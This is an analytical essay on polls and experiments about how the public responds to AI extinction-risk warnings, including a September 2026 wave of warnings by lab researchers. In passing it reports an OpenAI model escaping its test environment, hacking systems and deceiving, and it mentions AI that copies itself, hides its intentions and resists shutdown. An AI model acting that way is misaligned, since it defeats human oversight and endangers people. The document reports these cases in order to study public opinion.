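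### Why people accepted or rejected the 2023 statement

Days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults about it. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. But 68% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects on their daily lives. The poll had no comparison group and measured opinions only once, so it can't show that the statement changed anyone's mind.

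Rethink Priorities then asked another 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could count under more than one heading.

| Objection | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
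| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Distrust of the experts who signed is not among the reported themes. An explanation of how AI could cause extinction could answer several of the objections. One respondent admitted to not fully understanding AI, but didn't see why people couldn't just shut off the computer running it. Explaining that a capable system might copy itself elsewhere, or hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, at least addresses that objection, while saying that Geoffrey Hinton is worried does not.

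Explaining how AI could kill people would do less to persuade the largest group. Many of them objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and others thought climate change was more urgent. Among younger people, 43% raised other priorities, compared with 28% of older people. People who said AI isn't a threat yet, including one who couldn't get Siri to take down a text message reliably, might need to hear why preparation has to start early.

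Stated reasons can be rationalisations, as Rethink Priorities warns, and someone whose objection you answer may find another. Rethink Priorities didn't sort the comments of people who agreed, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky. So there is much better evidence about why people rejected the statement than about why they accepted it, and no way to tell how many were deferring to its signatories.

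### News items and a public talk

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for awareness of threats to humanity, describes the earliest test in its *Paper Summary*. In December 2022, Observatory researcher Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50, and showed each group one article or video. Before and after seeing it, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the probability that AI would do so. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants either moved AI up their list or added it.

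There was no control group, so some of this may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The material also mixed appeals to authority with explanation. It included a video of Elon Musk, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race, and a 500-word Vox article setting out the case. The data fit two explanations that readers gave for the CNN clip's success when Existential Risk Observatory posted the results online. One reader credited Hawking's reputation as a genius, and another credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also appears in the clip.

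In April 2023 the group repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, reporting the results in *AI X-risk in the News*:

| Item | Participants who trusted the outlet | Moved AI up their list or added it | Rise in average estimate (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | Over 80% | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | Over 80% | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
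| CNBC | Over 80% | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 80% | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Over 80% | – | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | 62% | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | 55% | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. The figures for concern fit this, but the estimates of extinction risk don't fit it well. Of the two articles in *Time*, one raised the average estimate almost three times as much as the other, and the Fox News video did about as well as *The Economist*. Only 50 people saw each item, and the items also differed in length, author and argument.

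A talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 gave people much more explanation. Nate Soares spent 13 minutes summarising the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered a survey both before and after. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level outcome rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. They count this as a rise from 50% to 70%.

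That overstates the change. Participants chose among seven ranges, so the median could only move by a whole range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up, and six moved down.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This is consistent with the explanation persuading people who hadn't heard it before. But newcomers also knew the least about what other experts think, so they had the most reason to take the speaker's word for it.

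The audience was also very unlike the general public, as 93% agreed with the 2023 statement before Soares spoke. The survey asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates, and some may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. There was no control group, and Soares helped to analyse the effect of his own talk. Everyone heard the arguments from the president of a research institute, so the survey can't separate the effect of his arguments from the effect of his standing.

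### Expert opinion against arguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the most direct comparison between citing expert opinion and explaining the risk. In the largest of four rounds, 500 Americans each read one of eleven short arguments. One cited expert opinion, and nine gave other reasons to expect a catastrophe, such as that people will build highly competent AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and therefore lose control of the future. The eleventh was a dummy that presented AI as a threat to humanity but gave as its only reason that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

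Participants estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or substantial disempowerment before and after reading an argument about AI risk. The argument from expert opinion was the least persuasive. AI Impacts noted that people "are constantly pointing at" this argument "in public". The most persuasive arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing catastrophic tools.

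This may partly reflect participants deferring to experts, although it seems like strong evidence against the consensus message. Participants read that experts give extinction a "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)". Before reading this, their median estimate was 11% and their mean was 24%. Someone who starts at 24% and gives the experts' estimate the same weight as their own falls to 14.5%. In Rethink Priorities' poll, the median American put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. An accurate message about the median researcher's estimate could therefore make the least worried people more worried and most others less so.

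A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* proposed instead testing individual experts with more extreme views, such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with Yann LeCun as a comparison. This would help show whether people respond to the expert or the number, as would testing a message with no number.

The results are too noisy for much confidence in the ranking, and AI Impacts calls the whole exercise "small and scrappy". About 45 people read each argument. Across the whole round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. In one of the rounds, a participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. In the small first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

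These movements in both directions also cast doubt on the Observatory's 40% figure, which counted everyone who moved AI up their list and ignored anyone who moved it down. By the same method, AI Impacts could have reported that its arguments worked on a fifth of its readers, although nearly as many moved the other way. The Observatory's average estimates don't have this problem, because decreases offset increases.

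Noah Wilson, who wanted to build a mass movement for AI safety, compared an expert text with three explanations in a pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. Each person read one of four texts:

- the views of experts, including a survey of researchers, Toby Ord's ranking of AI as the likeliest cause of extinction, and the signatories of the open letter that called for a pause
- an explanation of how AI systems take goals literally and acquire harmful sub-goals
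- an analogy with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it
- a story in which people gradually lose control as AI takes over more decisions

Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. But Wilson asked only how the text had affected them, and did not compare their views with an earlier answer or with the views of people who had not read it. People who have just read a warning may say out of politeness that it affected them.

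The story did best and the explanation of goals did worst, but the differences between the four texts weren't statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 for concern). With about 25 readers per text, an experiment would miss a true difference as large as the one Wilson observed more often than not, so this result doesn't show that the texts worked equally well. The expert text also contained a little explanation, since it described AI as a possible catastrophe that gradually weakens human institutions.

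Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups whose members turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each sentence. In July 2026, conservative and liberal groups heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

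In August, the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of how an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". The incident gave listeners who had dismissed catastrophe as conjecture a real example of part of it.

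The comparison is suggestive, but Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two versions of the script, and it changed other parts of the script as well. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. The executives' warnings were also a poor test of expert testimony, because the executives sell the technology they warn about. When Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked Americans about a warning from Musk, many took the danger seriously but most didn't trust him to manage it.

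The same focus groups supported specific rules, such as government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If that is true of the wider public, a campaign for these rules may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

### Changing the messenger and the message separately

An experiment about AI's effects on the environment shows how to separate a messenger from a message. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text that was either positive (AI saves energy) or negative (AI consumes as much energy as whole countries), and that came from either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's impact on the environment from −100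 to 100, and the ratings differed from the control group's as follows:

| | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from the positive text to the negative one moved the ratings by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved them by at most two. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, but the messenger made a significant difference to only one, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. The text had a much smaller effect on policy views, with the negative message raising support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale of the same length.

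The experiment shows that people respond to the substance of a message about AI when it has some, and that they care little whether a scientist or a journalist delivers it. It doesn't show that expert authority is unimportant, because the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so readers of both versions had scientists' word for it. Every text also contained factual claims about energy, so the experiment can't show how people respond when they hear only that experts are worried.

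Another method is to hide the speaker's name. For the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, American voters rated unattributed statements about AI by Altman, Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley and others, and agreed most with the pope's. Having a second group rate the same statements with the names attached would have shown how much each name affected agreement.

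In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field used a similar design on AI experts. Each expert read a passage by Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about other technologies, or an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. The news article provides a baseline, but the Russell passage combines a famous name with his arguments, so the study can't separate their effects. The participants also already work on AI, so they don't represent the public.

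### Tone, victims and willingness to act

Some larger experiments had proper comparison groups but tested other features of the message. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained how misuse or loss of control could lead to catastrophe, but one was frightening, one was hopeful and one was a mixture. The frightening article raised perceptions of the risk the most, increasing the share of people who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

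All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles weren't significant. Those readers also thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. This is better evidence than any before-and-after survey that an explanation can raise support for a policy. But all three articles contained an explanation, so we can't tell whether a warning from experts without one would have done as well.

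*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports another experiment, which compared statistics with stories. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read about dangers such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than versions that gave statistics about the scale of the problem. The most compelling was a hypothetical story about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. These results are a reason to expect the consensus message, which is also a statistic, to move people less than a story would, although nobody in the experiment read about experts' opinions.

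The best test of whether messages lead people to act used a real petition. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered, randomised experiment with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The experiment measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index from 0 to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a petition for AI regulation.

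This supports what Trippenbach and colleagues found when they asked Americans which messages would make them act. It is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that warning of extinction will bring about mass protests. But the lab's plan, in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was to vary the type of harm, so the experiment compares extinction with other subjects rather than comparing two ways of making people take extinction seriously.

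### An experiment that could separate them

The missing experiment would cross testimony with a causal account, by randomly assigning people to four groups:

| | No causal account | Causal account |
|---|---|---|
| No testimony | An unrelated text | How AI could cause extinction, with no experts |
| Testimony | What AI researchers believe, with no reasons | Both |

Suppose worry on a scale from 0 to 10 averages 4.0 in the group that reads the unrelated text, 4.3 with testimony alone, 4.5 with the causal account alone and 4.6 with both. Testimony adds 0.3 points for people who get no explanation but only 0.1 for people who do:

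(4.6 − 4.5) − (4.3 − 4.0) = −0.2.

In that case, people who understand how AI could cause extinction have less need for expert testimony. If the group given both an explanation and testimony averaged 5.1 instead, adding testimony to an explanation would raise the average by 0.6, and campaigners would do best to use both.

The design should avoid the mistakes of earlier tests. The four texts should be equally long, with several versions of each so that the result doesn't depend on one well-written paragraph. Some versions of the testimony should give the 5% median and others no number, since AI Impacts' figure may have lowered participants' estimates. Researchers should record participants' own estimates in a separate survey about a week earlier, to show who started above 5% and make it harder for people to remember and repeat their first answer. The sample should include enough conservatives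 to check whether they discount expert warnings, as the focus groups suggest.

Experiments should measure belief, priority and action separately. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. An experiment that measured only belief could count a message as successful even if it made no political difference. Participants should also rank AI against other problems and have a chance to sign a real petition or write to a representative. They should answer again several weeks later, because the effects of a single climate message had faded after six months.

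Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a given Cohen's *d* at the usual level of significance, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

people in each group. Consensus messages about climate change and other sciences changed beliefs by a *d* of about 0.1, which means almost 1,570 people per group. Detecting whether an explanation changes the effect of testimony by that much takes twice as many, or about 12,500 people in total. Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit 80 people for a few minutes each. At that rate, the first session would cost about $20,000.

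## How the public responded to researchers' warnings in September 2026

In September 2026, warnings from AI researchers reached far more people than any of these experiments could have recruited. The warnings were mostly expert testimony, and pollsters questioned thousands of Americans over the following weeks. But nearly everyone heard the warnings within a few days, so there was no comparison group, and the public had already been turning against AI for months.

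### What the researchers wrote

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a seven-post thread, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that, according to Coxon, Anthropic was racing because it thought it was the only responsible company and so wanted to reach superintelligence first.

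Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger replied that this was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also reported that Hubinger admitted Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence.

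Other researchers at the leading companies then agreed in public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts, including these:

| Author | Views | Probability of extinction | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 40.2 million | Over 10% within a decade | No plan for aligning superintelligence |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | 24.1 million | "Could" happen by the end of the decade | A race to self-improving AI (in an earlier post) |
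| Anna Wang, Anthropic | 2.0 million | None given | No scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI |
| Drake Thomas, Anthropic | 1.0 million | None given | None given |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | 0.5 million | Doesn't know | AI could go badly in several ways and is advancing at a "terrifying pace" |

Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that his day job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

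Axios counted more than 110 million views of Coxon's resignation post that week. By 13 September, according to paddo, his thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI. One person can account for many views, so far fewer than 169 million people read the thread, but many others heard about it on television news.

The people who spoke up weren't representative of AI researchers. Hubinger is a safety specialist, and his estimate for the next ten years is more than twice published researchers' median estimate for the next hundred. Wang called the worry "a common sentiment amongst my peers", which may be true of the companies where she has worked. But the phrase "the people building AI" suggests the whole field, and listeners had no way of knowing that many academics have hardly thought about the subject.

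### How little the posts explained

None of the posts in the table describes how anyone would die, and neither did the employees' statement in July. The posts only name a cause, AI that improves itself, and say that nobody knows how to control the result. On CNN the next evening, Coxon said that today's models didn't scare him as much as the idea of using AI to "make itself more intelligent". That helps a viewer understand why he thinks time is short, but not why a very intelligent computer would hurt people.

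Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, went slightly further. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios also quoted his view that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die". This links the loss of control to deaths, but still doesn't explain how it would cause them.

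Journalists tried to explain the danger. Axios described people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, and systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist attempts to shut them down. Anyone who started to worry after reading only the researchers' posts was mostly taking their word for it, but many people may have seen a fuller explanation by the time they were polled. The polls don't distinguish between these two groups.

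### How people heard "could" and "more than 10%"

A researcher who says "10%" may mainly mean that he is unsure, but outsiders can hear it as a safety alarm. The wording of the September posts made such misunderstandings more likely. "Could" gives no probability, and "more than 10%" has no upper limit, so a reader can't tell whether Hubinger meant 11% or 60%.

Research on other subjects suggests that people interpret vague statements of probability very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the report, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Since the people who chose that phrase disagreed this much about it, the public is unlikely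 to agree on what "could" means.

Psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková found that speakers tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcome in a range, while listeners take it to describe something fairly probable. If "could" works the same way, a researcher who says AI could kill everyone may be naming the worst case, and the audience may think he expects it.

Numbers avoid some of this confusion, but people don't treat small probabilities in proportion to their size. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from choices between gambles how heavily people weigh a possible loss with probability *p*:

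*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 ÷ (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

People treat a 10% chance of losing money as if it were about 17%, and a 1% chance as if it were about 4%. By the same weighting, halving an estimate of extinction risk from 10% to 5% would reduce its weight only from 17% to 11%, so an audience would respond less to the difference than it should. But these figures come from gambles for money in which the participants knew the odds. People who learn odds from experience often give rare events too little weight, and nobody has experienced human extinction.

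The estimate also changed as it spread. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which normally means ten years. paddo summarised this as over 10% "this decade", which ends in just over four years. At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance is about 1% a year over ten years, but about 2.4% a year over the shorter period. Hubinger had also written that "the risk from present models is low". Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, quoted this, but it isn't in the post that 40 million viewers saw.

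Hubinger's post had about 80 times as many views as Jason Wolfe's, which was more tentative and gave no probability of extinction. Hubinger has a more senior job and was replying directly to Coxon, so this doesn't prove that giving a probability makes a post spread further. Still, most people who encountered the warnings would have seen Hubinger's estimate and not Wolfe's "I don't know".

### Whether the warnings were marketing

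Anthropic was weeks away from its first public share sale, which Axios said could value the company at $2 trillion. Many people therefore saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or "fear marketing" meant to show investors how powerful the company's technology is.

Coxon had anticipated the suspicion, writing that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that, if anything, executives and senior researchers tone down what they say to the press. Drake Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" to improve humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, and that he expected many colleagues would too. Zeteo asked whether they would still do so once the share sale had brought in billions.

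Thomas gives up nothing by making his promise until somebody asks him to keep it. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, because he gave up his job, although he may have kept shares. Hubinger's admission is also hard to explain as advertising, because telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling what it is racing to build invites lawsuits and regulation. A defender of the marketing theory can reply that Hubinger called present models safe enough, and those are what customers buy. But the defender also has to explain why people who had left Anthropic and DeepMind, or who worked for a competitor, backed a warning that would help Anthropic sell shares.

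Speaking against one's own interest is evidence of sincerity, but someone who gives up a fortune because he thinks the world is about to end may still be wrong. The episode therefore weakens the charge that insiders exaggerate the danger to make money, but it doesn't show whether they are good judges of that danger.

Most Americans with an opinion thought AI leaders were sincere in warning that the technology could kill humanity. About half thought so, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which describes a poll for Politico. In another poll that month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Unless the two samples were very different, at least a quarter of Americans must believe the warnings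 are sincere without trusting the people who give them. These views are compatible, because a person who believes that executives expect a catastrophe, and sees them carry on regardless, has a good reason not to trust them.

### Polls before and after

The polls seem at first to show a jump in fear of extinction:

| Date | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Americans in a Yahoo/YouGov poll | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% at least somewhat likely |
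| May and June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity go extinct | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults (Politico) | How great a risk there is of advanced AI destroying humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| September 2026 | Adults polled by Quinnipiac University | How concerned they are that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

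The first two polls took place before the warnings, yet their results are 26 points apart. It's very unlikely that half of the worried people stopped worrying over the winter and spring. The pollsters asked about slightly different events, offered different answers and questioned different groups (voters or all adults). Since these differences can apparently change the result by 26 points, the ten-point gap between October 2025 and Politico's poll could come entirely from the wording. Someone who agrees with Hubinger would probably call a 10% risk "moderate" but wouldn't call extinction "somewhat likely".

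Politico's total consists of 17% who said AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20% who saw a "significant" risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, noted that another 22% saw very little risk or none. None of the researchers quoted above had said extinction was almost certain. If the 17% meant "almost certain" literally, deferring to Hubinger's estimate might well have made them less worried.

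The numbers were even higher in June, when 84% of 1,007 likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. That figure is probably too high, because the item combines two claims and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. The institute also argues for safety rules, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the poll shows that most voters were ready to express this worry three months before Coxon resigned.

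### The same question over several years

It's better to track public concern with one repeated question. Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, 1,989 adults that November, and smaller samples later. YouGov (2023) gives the November results, and MarketingProfs and YouGov (2025) report the later ones.

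| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November and December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points and then recovered most of the loss without any warning as famous as Coxon's. A change of a few points after September 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that Coxon's warning had affected public concern.

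YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Conservatives' concern was almost unchanged, at 44% compared with 45% in 2023. This fits the focus groups in which liberals found executives' warnings fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. The warnings may still have affected conservatives, since their concern could have dropped in 2024, when the national figure was at its lowest, and risen again since.

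Much of the change among liberals probably happened before the warnings. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share among Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to be concerned about some technology ending the human race (46% to 37%).

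People can also be "concerned about the possibility" of extinction either because they think it's likely or because it would be so terrible that even a tiny chance bothers them, and the question doesn't distinguish between the two. News coverage could raise their concern by making them think about extinction more often, without changing how likely they think it is.

Quinnipiac asked a different question before and soon after the warnings: whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% said more harm, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September, 53% did. This is the cleanest comparison between the two periods, and it shows no effect. But the question is a poor measure of fear of extinction. A nurse who saves an hour a day with AI could believe everything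 Coxon wrote and still say that AI does more good than harm in her daily life.

Polls also give no sign that the warnings convinced a large new group of Americans that AI is moving too fast. In May, 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll thought so (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In late September, 64% of 2,140 adults thought so in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The Associated Press poll used a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, while YouGov's respondents sign up themselves, so the seven-point fall may not reflect a real change in opinion.

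Some polls found rising worry about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) presented the results of an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported an increase in Britain too. In the American poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

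Other news could explain such an increase. On the day Politico published its poll, a headline beside Anadolu Agency's report said that OpenAI's "rogue agents" had probed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac University mentioned warnings about rogue agents when it introduced its own results. People who read about an AI system attacking a company had evidence of danger that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a similar incident had already proved persuasive in the August focus groups.

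Pollsters could have separated these influences better by interviewing the same people before and after and asking what they had heard. If concern had risen only among those who knew about Coxon, the warnings would be a more likely cause, though people who follow AI news would also have seen the stories about rogue agents.

### Support for slowing AI and for stopping it

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but far fewer want it to stop. When Quinnipiac University offered four options, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found the same. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing AI because it is already "good enough" (48%) and continuing for its benefits (31%). Politico did not offer slowing down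 as an option, so some people who wanted only that probably chose the pause.

Most Americans polled in late 2025 already wanted caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters favoured careful development in December 2025, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Two months earlier, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) found that nearly two thirds of 2,000 adults backed an immediate pause. That poll was for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, and its result is well above the 48% in Politico's poll after the warnings. Americans are unlikely to have become keener on AI in the meantime, so the gap is another sign that answers depend heavily on the question asked.

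Support for a ban in the AI Policy Institute's June survey depended heavily on the question. When voters had to choose between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was compulsory safety standards, only 21% did. Yet 82% of the same voters agreed with a very similar policy, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore both cite the survey.

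Most voters choose safety when it appears to have no drawback. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken a week after the warnings, 76% put safety ahead of innovation and 12% put innovation first. Quinnipiac University's question is more informative because it mentions a drawback. In that poll, 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". A politician could reasonably conclude from these polls that voters would welcome strict rules and accept some delay, but not that they want AI research to end.

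### Whether worry became pressure

The warnings might have changed how much people care about extinction compared with other problems, even if they changed few opinions about whether it will happen. Before September, extinction ranked low among people's concerns. In the YouGov survey of February and March, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, while 41% were concerned about the end of the human race. In Jain's poll, more than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction didn't count AI among their two most important issues.

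No pollster has repeated that question since the warnings, but the September polls give some clues. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost exactly as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told them his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

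Human control did better on this question than Trippenbach and colleagues' message tests suggested it would, since jobs came first in those tests and extinction last. But "keeping AI under human control" is a milder phrase than "preventing human extinction", and it could just as easily make people think of a chatbot that gives bad advice. People could also call every goal important, and about half said this even of technological innovation, so the answers don't show what they would give up for any of the goals.

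Worry about AI had already led to local political pressure over data centres, for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Fortune (2026) dates the change to February and March 2026, when several pollsters first found majorities against new data centres. By the time Coxon resigned, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about rising electricity prices, and other polls found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. Gallup (2026) found that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. Residents who fear higher electricity bills know which building to oppose and which council will decide, while people who fear superintelligence have no such obvious target.

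Several powerful people reacted before pollsters had measured public opinion. By 12 September, Amodei had published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it, as Landymore reported. Three days later, while Politico's pollsters were still interviewing people, news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create an AI standards body. The executives may have been responding to the posts themselves or to the uproar, but they can't have been responding to the September polls.

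Their promises were also limited. paddo called Amodei's proposal "a plan to keep building", and pointed out that a chief executive who agrees with the man who resigned over the danger no longer disputes the facts with him. Amodei could answer, much as the employees had in July, that no company can realistically slow down alone. Even listeners who accept this answer can see that the warnings hadn't stopped any of the companies.

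Politicians in Washington responded in line with positions they already held. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to Axios. President Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction and opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage. In the Associated Press poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, though just under half considered competition with China an important goal for AI policy. A science teacher in Utah complained to the Associated Press that the government was letting the companies "do whatever they want".

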